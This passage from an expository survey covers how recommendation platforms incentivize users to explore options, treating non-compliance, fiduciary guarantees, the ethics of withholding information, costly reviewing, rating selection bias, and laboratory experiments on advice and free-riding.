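3. If option 1 is worth 0.799 or more, the platform recommends it to user 2 and starts recommending option 2 with user 3, again until somebody accepts.
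4. Once it knows both values, it recommends the better option to everybody.

On average, the platform needs at most two users to find one who accepts. The informed users who refuse lose nothing, since they take the option that looks best to them.

But repeating the advice makes it less attractive. An uninformed user 3 who is told to take option 2 has to consider that user 2 may have refused it, which would mean option 1 is worth more than 0.4. This reduces her expected gain from complying, averaged over all cases, from about 0.09 to 0.02. The proof by Chakarov and colleagues leaves out this effect, but their conclusion still holds because the gain stays positive and is larger for later users. If more than about 64% of users were informed, user 3 would refuse, and the platform would have to recommend option 2 less often.

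If every user sees the history, this amounts to full transparency, and no message from the platform can encourage exploration. The platform can therefore tolerate many informed users but needs some uninformed ones.

### Learning from users who ignore advice

Users may also ignore recommendations because they have strong opinions, and their choices can then mislead the platform. Suppose half of users are enthusiasts who always take a training course and would earn 0.6 without it, while the other half are sceptics who never take it and earn 0.4. The course adds 0.1 for anyone who takes it. The enthusiasts therefore earn 0.7 and the sceptics 0.4, so the course appears to add 0.3.

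Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments*, solve this problem by treating recommendations as what statisticians call an *instrument*. A random recommendation affects a user's payoff only by changing what she chooses. The platform can therefore compare users by what it recommended to them and ignore what they actually chose:

effect of the option = (difference in average payoffs between the two recommendations) / (difference in the share of users who take the option).

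In an evaluation of a US job training programme, about 60% of the workers assigned to training took it, as did about 2% of the rest. If the average payoff were 0.058 higher among the workers assigned to training, the estimated effect of training would be 0.058/(0.60 − 0.02) = 0.1.

Low compliance makes this estimate less precise. If the platform recommends the option to half of its users and a share c of users do whatever it recommends, the paper's bound on the error is proportional to 1/(c√n) for n users. With 10% compliance, the platform needs a hundred times as many users for the same bound as with full compliance.

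Someone has to comply, however, and at first nobody has a reason to. Ngo and colleagues therefore start by letting users choose for themselves. Enthusiasts supply outcomes for the course and sceptics supply outcomes without it. The comparison is biased, but a large enough difference would convince even a sceptic that the course helps. Let P be the probability that sceptics assign to such a result, and let m be the amount they initially expect to lose by taking the course. In the next stage, the platform recommends the course to everyone if the difference is that large. Otherwise, it recommends the course only to a random share ρ of users. Sceptics comply as long as

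ρ ≤ P / (P + 4m).

If P is 10% and m is 0.05, the platform can explore with a third of users. This is also hidden exploration, but the platform has to persuade only the sceptics. The enthusiasts can keep ignoring the advice because the instrument corrects for their choices. As the estimate improves, more users find the advice worth following, and total regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

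The method fails if sceptics are certain that the course could not help much, because P is then zero. It also assumes that the course has the same effect on everyone. If enthusiasts benefit more than sceptics, the estimate describes only the users whose choices the recommendation changed.

### Priors that differ or that nobody knows

Ramalingam and colleagues drop the assumption that users share a prior. Users may hold different beliefs, and the platform need not know what those beliefs are. However, the model requires each user to be unsure of their position in the order in which users arrive.

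The argument uses a measure called *swap regret*, which groups users by the option the platform recommended to them. Each group's gain is how much more its members would have received in total if they had all taken the single option that was best for the group. Swap regret is the sum of these gains. If it is zero, no group would have done better by switching together to another option.

Low swap regret is almost the definition of an incentive-compatible recommendation. A user who thinks she is equally likely to be anywhere in line, and who is told to take a, sees herself as a random member of the group that got this advice. If the group cannot gain by switching to b, she cannot expect to gain by switching either. Some algorithms keep swap regret low for every sequence of payoffs, so the argument holds whatever her prior. She only needs to trust that the algorithm has this property and that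 other users follow their recommendations.

Real algorithms have some regret, and most users have a rough idea of when they arrived. The full result therefore needs three further conditions:

- A user must think she could be anywhere in a window of L consecutive users, where L is well above √T. Over shorter windows, the algorithm may do badly.
- She must see some chance that each option is clearly the best. Otherwise, a recommendation might be so rare that a low average regret would say little about it.
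- She must expect the options' values to change slowly, if at all. They may drift by less than about 1/√T per user, which is more than the earlier models allow.

The theorem guarantees that she can gain only a small amount by disobeying. Suppose there are two options with fixed values, each has a 10% chance of being better than the other by at least 0.3, and the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. With a million users and a window of 100,000, the most she could gain is about 0.8, which is nearly the entire range of payoffs. With a hundred million users and a window of ten million, it is about 0.07.

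Ramalingam and colleagues say that customer number 113,495 needs to be uncertain about their position in the sequence by roughly 500 places either way. This is on the order of √T, but the same formula gives no useful guarantee for a platform of that size. They also describe a version for shorter windows, but it may no longer keep regret low over the whole sequence of users.

When a recommendation is only approximately in users' interest, they may follow it, which helps the platform, or stay with what they know, which can prevent exploration altogether. Chakarov and colleagues give an example of the second case. Suppose option 1 is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, while option 2 is worth 0.48 or 0.51. If users ignore differences of less than 0.04, they may all take option 2 out of habit. The platform then never observes option 1, and nothing it learns about option 2 can make option 1 look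 better by as much as 0.04.

They find a similar problem when users have no single prior. Suppose either option 1 or option 2 is worth 0.5 and the other is worth 0, but nobody has any view about which. Option 3 is worth 0.25 or 0.55. If users accept any advice that is not clearly wrong, the platform can identify the best option after at most two users. If users choose for themselves among the options they find defensible, they may always take option 3, because either of the others could be worth 0. Half of the time, option 3 is worth 0.25, so they would keep getting 0.25 when they could get 0.5.

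### A guarantee for each user

In the models so far, a platform may recommend an option it expects to be worse for the user. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) examines how much a platform can still explore if it has a duty to each user individually. The default option is the one a user would choose on her own before seeing any outcomes. Given everything the platform knows, the expected payoff from its recommendation must be at least as high as the value of the default option. If the platform chooses the recommendation by lottery, this requirement applies to the average over the lottery.

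In the running example, this guarantee rules out all the exploration that persuasion made possible. Once the platform finds that option 1 is worth 0.8, it cannot recommend option 2, which has an expected value of 0.5. The long-run payoff is 0.733 per user instead of 0.8, no better than under full transparency.

Having three options leaves more room for exploration. Suppose option 1 is equally likely to have any whole-number value from 1 to 30, option 2 any from 1 to 20, and option 3 any from 1 to 10. The means are 15.5, 10.5 and 5.5, so option 1 is the default. User 1 finds that option 1 is worth 8.

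1. The platform may recommend option 2, whose mean is above 8. It may not recommend option 3 every time, but it can choose between options 2 and 3 by tossing a fair coin, because the average is then exactly 8.
2. If option 2 comes up and turns out to be worth 9, the platform can use the extra 1 to pay for more exploration. It recommends option 3 with probability 2/7 and option 2 otherwise, which again averages 8, until somebody has tried option 3.
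3. If option 2 comes up and is worth less than 8, the platform has nothing left to balance against option 3, so nobody tries it.

The order of exploration therefore matters. Bahar and colleagues show how to compute the best lotteries. They also prove that, with enough users who do not know their place in line, their algorithm is incentive-compatible and comes arbitrarily close to the best payoff the guarantee permits.

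With ten options and ten possible values, a platform without the guarantee could in some cases give users at least 6.3 times as much on average as a platform with it. But if every option is equally likely to have any of the possible values, the ratio is at most 8/7.

A stricter version of the guarantee forbids lotteries that include any option whose expected value is below the default's. The platform could then recommend option 2 in the example but never option 3. With ten options and ten values, this restriction can reduce the average payoff by a further factor of about 2.5.

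Both guarantees are weaker than the word "fiduciary" suggests, because they compare a recommendation only with the default, even when the platform has found something better. In step 2, the platform knows that option 2 is worth 9 but still gives the next user a lottery worth 8. An adviser required to offer each client the best option known so far could not do this.

### The dispute over withholding information

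Bahar and colleagues argue that users may see exploratory advice as a betrayal of trust, since the platform recommends something it expects to be worse than what they would have chosen themselves. The objection is stronger when the stakes are higher. They consider it clearly unethical for a doctor to recommend a treatment she thinks inferior, even if other patients would benefit from the results. The law forbids financial advisers who have a fiduciary duty from doing the equivalent.

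The main defence is that users can know the rule and still benefit from it. In the running example with a thousand users, the best recommendations leave users 2 and 3 worse off than transparency does, but someone who is equally likely to be anywhere in line gains about 0.066 on average, so she would favour the policy before learning her place. This argument is reasonable for restaurants and songs, where a bad recommendation does little harm and the same person is sometimes an early user and sometimes a late one. It is much weaker for a patient who faces a serious illness once.

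It also requires that users know the rule. A policy in the paper by Chakarov and colleagues shows why. Two options look equally good, and user 1 picks either. If she takes the uncertain one, the platform tells user 2 what it was worth. If she takes the other, the platform sends user 2 a random number that makes the uncertain option look good. A user who knows the rule understands that the number may be meaningless and is still right to try the uncertain option, but a user who doesn't know it would mistake a made-up number for a real result.

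Selective disclosure avoids that problem because every review is genuine. But it still withholds information. The last member of an early group sees only two reviews even if the platform already has hundreds of thousands. Koh and Li's period of silence is open to the same objection.

European law regulates what platforms say about their rules more than what they reveal about past outcomes. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also describe any options users have for changing these parameters and, if there are several options for ordering information, let users switch between them easily at any time. The article does not apply to most small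 firms. Article 38 adds that very large platforms must offer at least one option not based on profiling the user.

Article 27 does not require a platform to publish every past outcome, nor does it forbid exploration. It partly helps to meet the theory's requirement that users know the recommendation rule and believe in it, since a public description backed by fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover gives users some reason to believe it. But a list of main criteria is much less than a user would need to calculate what a recommendation implies. It is also unclear from the text whether a platform that explores with 2% of its recommendations must disclose this as a main parameter.

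The right to switch may have a larger effect. A user who chooses a list sorted by average rating sees much of the past record, like the informed users in Chakarov and colleagues' example. The platform can still explore through users who keep its standard recommendations, but exploration takes longer as more users switch, and if everyone switched, the platform would be back to full transparency.

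## Models of users who must investigate or report at a cost

In most of the models so far, each choice leaves a truthful record without any effort or expense by the user. But a user may have to spend time or money to learn anything worth recording, and she may not bother to report it. *(Pro-)Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure* (Bénabou and Vellodi, 2025) cites surveys in which only about 10% of consumers regularly leave reviews. A platform that gets people to try more options may therefore learn little from the extra trials.

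### Users who can check for themselves

*Crowd Learning without Herding* (Glazer, Kremer and Perry, 2015) studies users who can investigate an option themselves or rely on what others chose. In one example, a crowdfunding site has data on whether each user backs a project, but not on whether she investigated it or how it turned out. A later version of the paper appeared in 2021 as *The Wisdom of the Crowd When Acquiring Information Is Costly*.

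Suppose a project is equally likely to be sound or to have a hidden flaw. A user gets 1 for backing a sound project or rejecting a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. She can investigate, which costs her 0.09, uncovers an existing flaw half the time, and never produces a false alarm. Investigating is worthwhile only if she thinks the project has at most an 82% chance of being sound.

Under full transparency, users 1 to 3 investigate. If none of them finds a flaw, the chance that the project is sound rises to 89%, so user 4 backs it without investigating and everyone after her does the same. If there is a flaw, all three miss it one time in eight. A planner who gives each user 90% of the previous user's weight would have up to six users investigate, because one discovery protects everybody who comes later.

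The platform can't get this result by announcing any flaw at once and otherwise asking users to investigate. User 4 would infer from the request that nobody had found a flaw, and would back the project without investigating. The best policy has three phases:

1. The platform tells users 2 and 3 everything, because they want to investigate whenever the planner would want them to.
2. It asks users 4 and 5 to investigate if nobody has found a flaw, and sometimes even if somebody has. It does the latter in 11% of such cases for user 4 and 17% for user 5. A user who gets the request then puts the chance that the project is sound at 82%, so she is just willing to investigate.
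3. From user 6 onwards, it reveals everything and nobody investigates.

Phase 2 is costly. A user who investigates a project that the platform already knows is flawed pays 0.09 and still backs it half of the time, for an average loss of 0.59. Glazer and colleagues prove that the best policy is the one a planner would choose if the cost of investigating rose from c to

c + (1 − q + c) × (p − p̂) / p̂

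whenever p is above p̂. Here q is the chance of uncovering an existing flaw, p is the probability that the project is sound given everything the platform knows, and p̂ is the users' own cutoff of 82%. For user 5, this cost is about 0.18 and the expected gain, including later users, is about 0.29. For user 6, the cost is 0.20 and the gain only 0.15, so the platform stops one user earlier than the planner.

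In this model, more investigation produces more usable information. The chance of missing a flaw falls from 1 in 8 to 1 in 32, although about 8% of user 4's investigations and 13% of user 5's are wasted on flaws the platform already knows about. The platform can achieve roughly the same result without private messages by freezing the public tally of backers after the first few users and updating it after user 5.

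Information from others can also encourage a user to investigate if it arrives after her own research. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* points out that a small amount of research is often worthless by itself, because it could not change the user's decision. If she knows that free information will follow, her own findings are worth some effort, because the two together might change her decision.

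### What users keep to themselves

Bénabou and Vellodi model three users who arrive in turn and can choose whether to report. Each thinks only of herself when deciding whether to buy a product, but only of later users when deciding whether to review it. She can stay silent but cannot lie, and some users have no opportunity to leave a review.

For example, in a version with three possible experiences, the product costs 0.56 and starts with a 60% chance of being good. It is worth 1 on average if it is good and 0 if it is bad.

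| User 1's experience | Probability if the product is good | Probability if it is bad | Chance that it is good, given this experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delightful | 50% | 10% | 88% |
| Disappointing | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| Dreadful | 10% | 40% | 27% |

Suppose half of users can leave a review, and user 1 is disappointed. If she reports this, neither user 2 nor user 3 will buy. If she stays silent, user 2 buys and loses about 0.015 on average, but user 3 gains 0.04 on average because user 2 may leave an informative review. User 1 therefore stays silent. If her experience is dreadful, the others would lose about 0.42 in total from her silence, so she reports it. She also reports a delightful experience, since she has no reason to hide it.

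Bénabou and Vellodi prove that whenever users withhold experiences to encourage further trials, they withhold the mildly bad ones and report the good and very bad ones. A missing review is therefore a bad sign, and in the example it lowers user 2's estimate from 60% to 58%. She still buys because user 1 may have been unable to leave a review.

A platform might respond to the lack of reviews by making them easier to write. The effects can be surprising.

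| Users able to leave a review | First users who leave one | Chance that user 2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 84% |
| 30% | 17% | 93% |
| 80% | 45% | 82% |
| 100% | at least 56% | 34% |

At 25%, user 2 is so unlikely to leave a review that having her try the product isn't worth the expected loss, so user 1 reports being disappointed. At 30%, the trial is worthwhile, and user 1 stays silent. At 100%, user 1's silence no longer keeps user 2 willing to try the product, because user 2 knows that user 1 could have left a review. Trials and reviews move in opposite directions at each step in the table, so a platform has to decide whether it lacks trials or reviews before it subsidizes reviewing.

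*Designing Social Learning* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2025) shows that when reviewers can lie, those who care about later users inevitably write noisy reviews, whether or not they can commit to a reporting rule in advance. In a laboratory experiment reported in *When Public Signals Backfire*, people disclosed less when a public signal was more favourable, because others then interpreted silence more generously. The paper's theory shows that the public signal can leave those others less informed than they would have been without it.

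*Information aggregation with costly reporting* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Stewart, 2018) studies a group with common interests whose members can each reveal what they know at a cost. A large group nearly always makes the right decision in one of two situations, but in the other its chance of error does not vanish as the group grows. Payments between members can solve this problem, but the earlier model of reward drift shows that they may also influence what people report.

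Users may still learn enough from incomplete reporting. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model to eBay data in *Learning from Online Ratings* and found that, despite biased ratings, the chance of correctly identifying a seller's type was above 95% after 25 transactions.

More reports do not necessarily bring a proportional gain in information. In *Ask More, Hear Less*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied the game store Steam, which in 2019 began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. There were then 4.25 times as many reviews just above that threshold as just below it. Individual reviews became less responsive to changes in a game, but the extra volume roughly made up for this, with no detectable loss of information about such changes overall. However, above the threshold, rating labels with fixed cut-offs responded to only 12% of downturns in early players' opinions,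 down from 42%. A platform that starts prompting for reviews should therefore recalibrate its rating labels.

### Who buys, and so who reviews

Even if every buyer leaves an honest review, buyers are not typical users. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Reviews*, write a buyer's payoff as

θ + ζ + Q − p,

where θ is the part of her taste that she knows before buying, ζ is the part she discovers afterwards, Q is 1 for a good product and 0 for a bad one, and p is the price. She buys if her expected payoff is at least zero, and her review depends on her actual payoff.

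In one example from Acemoglu and colleagues, a bad product is free, ζ is always zero, and θ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. If users expect the product to be good, nearly all of them take it and half of the reviews are positive. If they expect it to be bad, only those with a positive θ take it, and all of the reviews are positive. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the *selection effect*, in which only the keenest customers take a product with a bad reputation, and they give it better reviews.

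Users can correct for this if they see every past choice and review in order, because they can work out what each earlier buyer expected. Learning then succeeds if the keenest user would still buy a product she was sure was bad:

(highest θ) + (average ζ) − p ≥ 0.

Otherwise, bad reviews may stop all purchases before users know the truth. A low enough price prevents this.

Users who see only a summary, such as the share of positive reviews, don't know what earlier buyers expected. They still learn whether a product is good if good products always get a higher share than bad ones, whatever their buyers expected. This condition fails in another of the paper's examples, where a bad product that only enthusiasts buy gets about 75% positive reviews and a good product that everybody buys gets about 62%. Even with unlimited ratings, users may then be unsure whether a product is good. The platform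 can fix this in the example by reporting positive reviews as a share of all potential customers, including those who did not buy.

When learning succeeds, the odds in favour of the truth grow exponentially. The rate is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are:

D = sum over all possible reviews of μ × log(μ/ν).

μ is the probability of a given review under the true quality, and ν is its probability under the opposite quality. With the full history, both probabilities are for buyers with the same expectations, but with a summary, ν is for the buyers the product would have had if its quality had been the opposite.

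Suppose half of potential users are enthusiasts, who always buy, and the other half buy only if they expect the product to be good. Enthusiasts like a good product 90% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time. For the others, the figures are 50% and 20%. If the product is good, everybody eventually buys it and 70% like it. The table shows how many further users it then takes to multiply the odds in favour of the truth by 100.

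| What users see | Share of positive reviews if the product were bad | Further users needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every review in order | 35% | 18 |
| Every review in order, with each reviewer's type | 50% from enthusiasts, 20% from others | 16 |
| Positive reviews as a share of all reviews | 50% | 56 |
| Positive reviews as a share of all potential customers | 25% | 10 |

Users can therefore learn much more slowly from a simple percentage than from the full history, or faster, depending on whether the percentage counts people who did not buy. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that more detailed ratings speed up learning, as long as users keep the same standards for each rating. Adding a third rating option can slow learning if it changes those standards.

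Paying more people to try a product increases the number of reviews more than it speeds up learning. Suppose the product in the table is good but users think it is bad, so only enthusiasts buy it. Paying everyone else to buy it would double the number of reviews but speed up learning by only about 38%, even if the payments didn't affect what people wrote. This is because the other users' reviews are less informative, and readers cannot tell them apart from enthusiasts' reviews. Showing each customer group's ratings separately would recover some of the lost information.

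All these results assume that users know how tastes vary and correct for it. Chen, Li and Talluri (2019), in *Reviews and Self-selection Bias with Operational Implications*, find that when people buy based on uncorrected ratings, self-selection makes products, especially niche ones, look better than they are.

### Paying to read earlier judgments

Kovalenko and Lukyanov (2026), in *Who Enters the Record?*, model a platform that sells access to earlier users' decisions on a yes-or-no question and records only its customers' decisions. Each user has done some private research before deciding whether to pay.

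Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, access to the record costs 0.10, and the record starts with one recommendation that is right 75% of the time. A user whose own research is right 70% of the time would gain only 0.05 by reading the recommendation, so she doesn't pay. Only users whose research is right at most 65% of the time buy access. They all follow the recommendation because it is more reliable than their own research, so the record stays 75% accurate however many customers the service attracts.

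If the record starts with several recommendations, buyers sometimes disagree with it and it can improve. But at a price of 0.10, nobody whose own research is more than 90% accurate will pay. Kovalenko and Lukyanov prove that the confidence the record supports in either answer then can't exceed about 98.8%, unless it started higher.

Under one proposal, the service asks each customer for a preliminary decision before she sees the record of earlier customers' decisions, and for a revised decision afterwards. It records both. A lottery occasionally makes the preliminary decision binding, which gives her a reason to take it seriously. Because the preliminary decisions are independent of one another, the record eventually reveals the right answer even though each customer's own research is weak.

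The table gives their calculated example, in which the preliminary decision is binding 5% of the time and the service reduces its fee to 0.095.

| What the service records | Users who pay | Fee income per user | Correct decisions among all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions only, any number of customers | 60% | 0.060 | 72.7% |
| Both decisions, first customer | 60% | 0.057 | 72.2% |
| Both decisions, after 4 customers | 72% | 0.068 | 73.8% |
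| Both decisions, after 12 customers | 100% | 0.095 | 82.0% |
| Both decisions, in the long run | 100% | 0.095 | 98.1% |

Attracting more customers adds nothing to the record under the first rule but improves it under the second. The second rule loses the service some income at first, so an impatient owner might not adopt it. Another solution is to record the decisions of some people who don't pay. Even a small constant chance of recording each one is enough if there are always some users whose private research is so strong that access isn't worth the price.

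Changing what users see is a more limited remedy if the platform still records only final decisions. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (2026) shows that giving people less precise information about earlier choices makes their own choices more informative but also leads to more mistakes. In its model, no disclosure policy can make learning fully efficient, even with a finite budget for payments. Kovalenko and Lukyanov's rule partly avoids this tradeoff by recording what a user thinks before she sees the crowd's view, while still letting her use that view in most of her final decisions. The service must be able to enforce the preliminary decision, so the rule would not work for comments that users can freely withdraw.

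## Laboratory and online experiments on advice and exploration

The models make assumptions about how people respond to advice and to one another's results. Researchers can test some of these by paying people to make choices in simplified markets, where the researcher knows what every option is worth and what each person has seen.

### Letting others explore

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, tested the basic premise that people explore too little when others share the benefit. In their experiment, 100 people in Sydney played in groups of two or three. Each player had a safe option that paid 10 points a second and a risky option that was equally likely to be good or bad. A good one paid 2,500 points at random moments, about once every 100 seconds on average, and a bad one never paid. Players could switch at any time and saw one another's choices and payoffs. Each game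 ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average.

In half of the groups, the risky option was either good for everybody or bad for everybody, so players could learn from each other's trials. In the other half, each player's risky option was good or bad independently, so players could not learn from each other.

A lone player should keep trying the risky option until the chance that it is good falls to 23%, which takes about two minutes without a success. A pair that wanted to maximize its joint payoff would continue until 16%. (The paper's table lists 10%, but its formula and its payoff calculations imply 16%.)

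Two people who explore together become pessimistic twice as fast as one person exploring alone, so they should stop sooner even if neither is free-riding. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore compared players who had equally good reason to be optimistic. The comparison was most informative when the chance of a good option was between 23% and about 35%, because a lone player should still explore in that range, but a player with a shared option would rather let somebody else do it.

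| | Pairs, shared option | Pairs, separate options | Threes, shared option | Threes, separate options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent exploring when the chance was 23% to about 35% | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time spent exploring when the chance was above about 36% | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Time with exactly one explorer, before any success | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Cases where a player explored, stopped and never went back, or never stopped | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
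| Average payoff in points | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

The first row is the evidence of free-riding. The second row complicates that evidence, because players with a shared option also held back from exploring when it was best for them whatever the others did. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that these players meant to free-ride later and misjudged when to start. In pairs, but not in groups of three, sharing reduced exploration significantly more where free-riding is advantageous than where it is not.

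The players also failed to reach the best outcome that self-interested players could sustain, in which everybody explores until the chance falls to 23% and then stops. Instead they seem to have taken turns, with one person exploring while the others watched. Eye-tracking data fit this account. In pairs, players directed 39% of their glances at their partner's payoffs when the option was shared, and 14% when it was not.

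Free-riding lowered expected payoffs only slightly in this game. Hoelzemann and Klein calculate that a lone player can expect 1,621 points, a member of an ideal pair 1,715, and a member of a pair that free-rides about 1,690. Free-riding therefore loses the pair about a quarter of what it could gain by sharing information. The players also had more reason to explore than a diner who visits a site once, since they could use what they learned a few seconds later.

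Chernulich, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) found a similar response to free information. Their participants chose between an option with a fixed payoff and a risky option whose payoff changed over time. More participants chose the risky option when only those who chose it could see its payoff.

People can explore too little even when no one else is involved. In *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, Hudja found that people who played alone commonly stopped exploring earlier than predicted, possibly because they disliked risk or misjudged probabilities. A payment that only just covers a user's expected loss may therefore be too small. People also reason more simply than the models assume. In *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, Hudja and Woods found that simple rules best described an overwhelming majority of their participants. Under one such rule, a person usually repeats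 a choice that has just paid off and usually switches after one that has not.

### Advice and example

Recommendation policies give people advice instead of the record of past outcomes, so they depend on how seriously people take advice. Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, compared receiving advice with seeing other people's choices. In each round, eight participants each had a private number between −10 and 10. They took turns predicting whether the sum of all eight numbers was positive or negative, and earned $2 for a correct prediction.

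Some participants saw what the previous person had predicted. Others saw only what the previous person advised them to predict, and the adviser earned $1 if their prediction was correct. An adviser does best to recommend her own prediction, so in theory the advice and the prediction contain the same information.

Participants did not treat advice and choices as equivalent. Before seeing her own number, each participant set a cutoff, and the computer predicted a positive sum if her number was above it. Her cutoff therefore showed which way she was leaning. In theory, participants should always have leaned towards the previous person's advice or choice. They leaned towards advice 74.1% of the time and against it 16.8% of the time, but towards a choice only 44.2% of the time and against it 39.2% of the time.

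People may have followed advice more readily than example because advisers already knew their own numbers, while the choices came from cutoffs that people had set before knowing theirs. Çelen and colleagues ran another version in which everybody saw their number before choosing, and people still followed advice more readily.

This is encouraging for platforms that give recommendations, but the advisers had no reason to mislead anyone. A platform that explores sometimes recommends an option that is worse for the user, and people may respond differently if they know this.

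### Advice designed for the group

*For the 'Greater Good'* (Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol, 2024) studied advice that benefits a group but may not benefit the person who receives it. The researchers recruited 2,600 people online and put them in groups of four, each with two places in option A and two in option B. Option A was worth 300 points to everyone, while B's value differed from person to person. Participants said which option they preferred, and the computer then filled the places in random order.

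This was a one-shot allocation problem. Participants did not learn from each other's outcomes and got no feedback between decisions. Individual and group interests conflicted because places were limited, not because anyone needed to explore. The experiment therefore tests only one step of the theory, whether people follow recommendations that are in their interest and refuse those that are not.

Some participants knew only the probabilities of B's possible values. Others knew exactly what B was worth to them. A third group knew the probabilities and received a recommendation, which they knew the computer chose to maximize the group's total payoff.

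Each participant made two decisions. In the first, B was worth 100, 300 or 500 points, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. A recommendation of B meant that the participant was likely to value it more than others did, which raised its expected value from 300 to about 374. Following the advice was therefore best for both the participant and the group. In the second decision, all of B's values were 100 points lower. A recommendation then raised B's expected value only to about 274, so a selfish participant would still choose A.

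| Decision | Recommended option | Share who should follow, in theory | Share who followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 100% | 80% |
| First | B | 100% | 69% |
| Second | A | 100% | 95% |
| Second | B | 0% | 38% |

Across both decisions, about 71% of participants chose the recommended option. In the second row, which matters most for exploration, nearly a third of participants turned down a risky option even though the advice made it worth about a quarter more than the safe one. The policies described earlier often leave explorers almost indifferent between the options, which gives them much less reason to comply.

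Dasgupta and colleagues attribute the 38% in the last row largely to misunderstanding. About two-thirds of the participants who received recommendations got at least one question wrong on a quiz about the rules. But misunderstanding, as measured by the quiz, explains only part of the result. In the second decision, 77% of those who made a mistake chose A, compared with 85% of those who made none. Very few participants said their reason was to help others.

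The next table shows the average total payoff per group. The last row is what the best possible allocation would yield on average.

| What participants knew about B | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 1,195 | 1,010 |
| Probabilities and a recommendation | 1,262 | 1,031 |
| Exact value | 1,278 | 1,077 |
| Best possible allocation | 1,348 | 1,148 |

In theory, recommendations that withhold some information should have produced the best possible allocation in the first decision and beaten full information. They did improve on the probabilities alone, but not detectably on full information. In the second decision, full information did significantly better than recommendations, which did not significantly improve on the probabilities alone.

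### Private and public recommendations

In *Persuading an audience*, Ziegler (2023) tested the incentive-compatibility condition more directly. Two participants decided whether to invest without knowing whether conditions were good or bad. A computer with this information recommended investing whenever conditions were good and sometimes when they were bad. Ziegler varied how often it recommended investing in bad conditions.

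Participants followed between 78% and 90% of recommendations when the bad advice was rare enough that they should have followed all of them, and 66% when it was too frequent for that. Compliance therefore fell when this condition failed, as predicted, but people did not suddenly stop complying. Their beliefs were fairly close to what Bayes' rule implies, although they adjusted them somewhat too little.

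The experiment also compared private recommendations with public ones that both participants could see. If each participant gains less by investing when the other invests too, private recommendations should in theory be more persuasive. Navigation apps face a similar situation when they try to spread drivers over several roads. But in the experiment, private recommendations were no more persuasive than public ones.

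Ziegler gives two reasons. First, private advice is harder to reason about because each person has to guess what the other has heard, and this made behaviour more erratic. Second, people seemed to dislike unequal treatment. Participants were less likely to invest after they had received bad private advice and their partner had not, but bad advice given to both had no such effect. This is a problem for hidden exploration, which singles out a few users for advice that may be bad for them.

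In a second experiment, people gave the advice instead of a computer, and they earned more when participants invested. They tended to give bad advice at least as often as participants should in theory tolerate. Participants followed their advice only slightly less than the computer's.

### When mistakes produce exploration

An exploration policy can still work when some users don't comply. If a quarter of users ignore advice at random, a platform needs to ask only 1.33 users on average to get one trial of an option. Later users also learn nothing about the options from a random refusal, so it is less harmful than a refusal by someone who privately knows that the usual option is good, as in the example by Chakarov and colleagues.

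Mistakes can also produce exploration under full transparency. Suppose user 1 in the running example finds a 0.8, and each later user has a one-in-ten chance of mistakenly picking option 2, which looks worse. On average, somebody will try option 2 after about ten users, and everyone will then know its value.

In the experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues, 17% of participants who knew the exact payoffs chose against their own interest at least once in two decisions. Such errors could make transparency look better in an experiment than it would be among careful users, because mistakes can substitute for planned exploration. They are a less efficient substitute when outcomes are noisy, because one mistaken choice reveals little and people keep making mistakes after the best option is clear.

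### Ratings in sequences of thirty people

The experiment in *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) was closer to a real review site. Participants could pay to take one of two quizzes about celebrities and other public figures and earn money for correct answers, or keep their money and do a free counting task. Those who took a quiz could then rate it from one to five stars. Participants entered one at a time, in separate sequences of 30, and saw the average rating and number of ratings from earlier participants in their own sequence. Half of each sequence was under 30 years old and half was over 50.

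In one version, the same quiz was easier for everybody. Without ratings, only 32% of buyers chose it, mainly because people preferred the label "Blue", which happened to belong to the harder quiz. With ratings, 73% of buyers in the second half of each sequence chose the easier quiz, and buyers in that half earned about 14% more on average than without ratings.

Most users therefore started with the worse option, and the ratings corrected this. But about a third of buyers chose the easier quiz without any help, so this doesn't test the case in which everyone starts with the same option. Even among buyers who had ratings, about 30% chose the quiz with the lower average. The models of transparent platforms assume that nobody does this, at least when users share the same tastes and view of the evidence.

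In another version, one quiz suited younger people and the other suited older people. Ratings did not change average earnings in this version, but they affected who earned more. When the younger people's quiz had an extra one-star advantage in the ratings, young participants earned £0.77 more. Older participants earned about £0.19 less, though that difference could be due to chance.

Bohren and colleagues tried three remedies for differing tastes:

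- **Separate ratings from each age group.** Later participants earned 13% more than with pooled ratings.
- **Hiding a quiz's ratings until it had five.** This did not raise average earnings or make the sequences more alike. Results depended less on the tastes of the first customers, but more on which quiz reached five ratings first.
- **A personal recommendation instead of ratings.** Earnings rose by about £0.31 compared with no information.

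The second remedy resembles the period of silence that Koh and Li propose, but in their policy the silence ends at a fixed time for both options. In the experiment, the silence could end earlier for the quiz that more people chose, which gave that quiz an advantage. The result is therefore not strong evidence against Koh and Li's policy.

For the third remedy, Bohren and colleagues report that 91% of participants followed the recommendation. This must refer to buyers, since about 16% of participants bought neither quiz, so about 76% of all participants took the recommended quiz. The algorithm used results from people who had chosen without ratings and recommended the quiz with the higher expected payoff for the participant, so none of its recommendations were meant for exploration.

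### Recognizing a biased recommender

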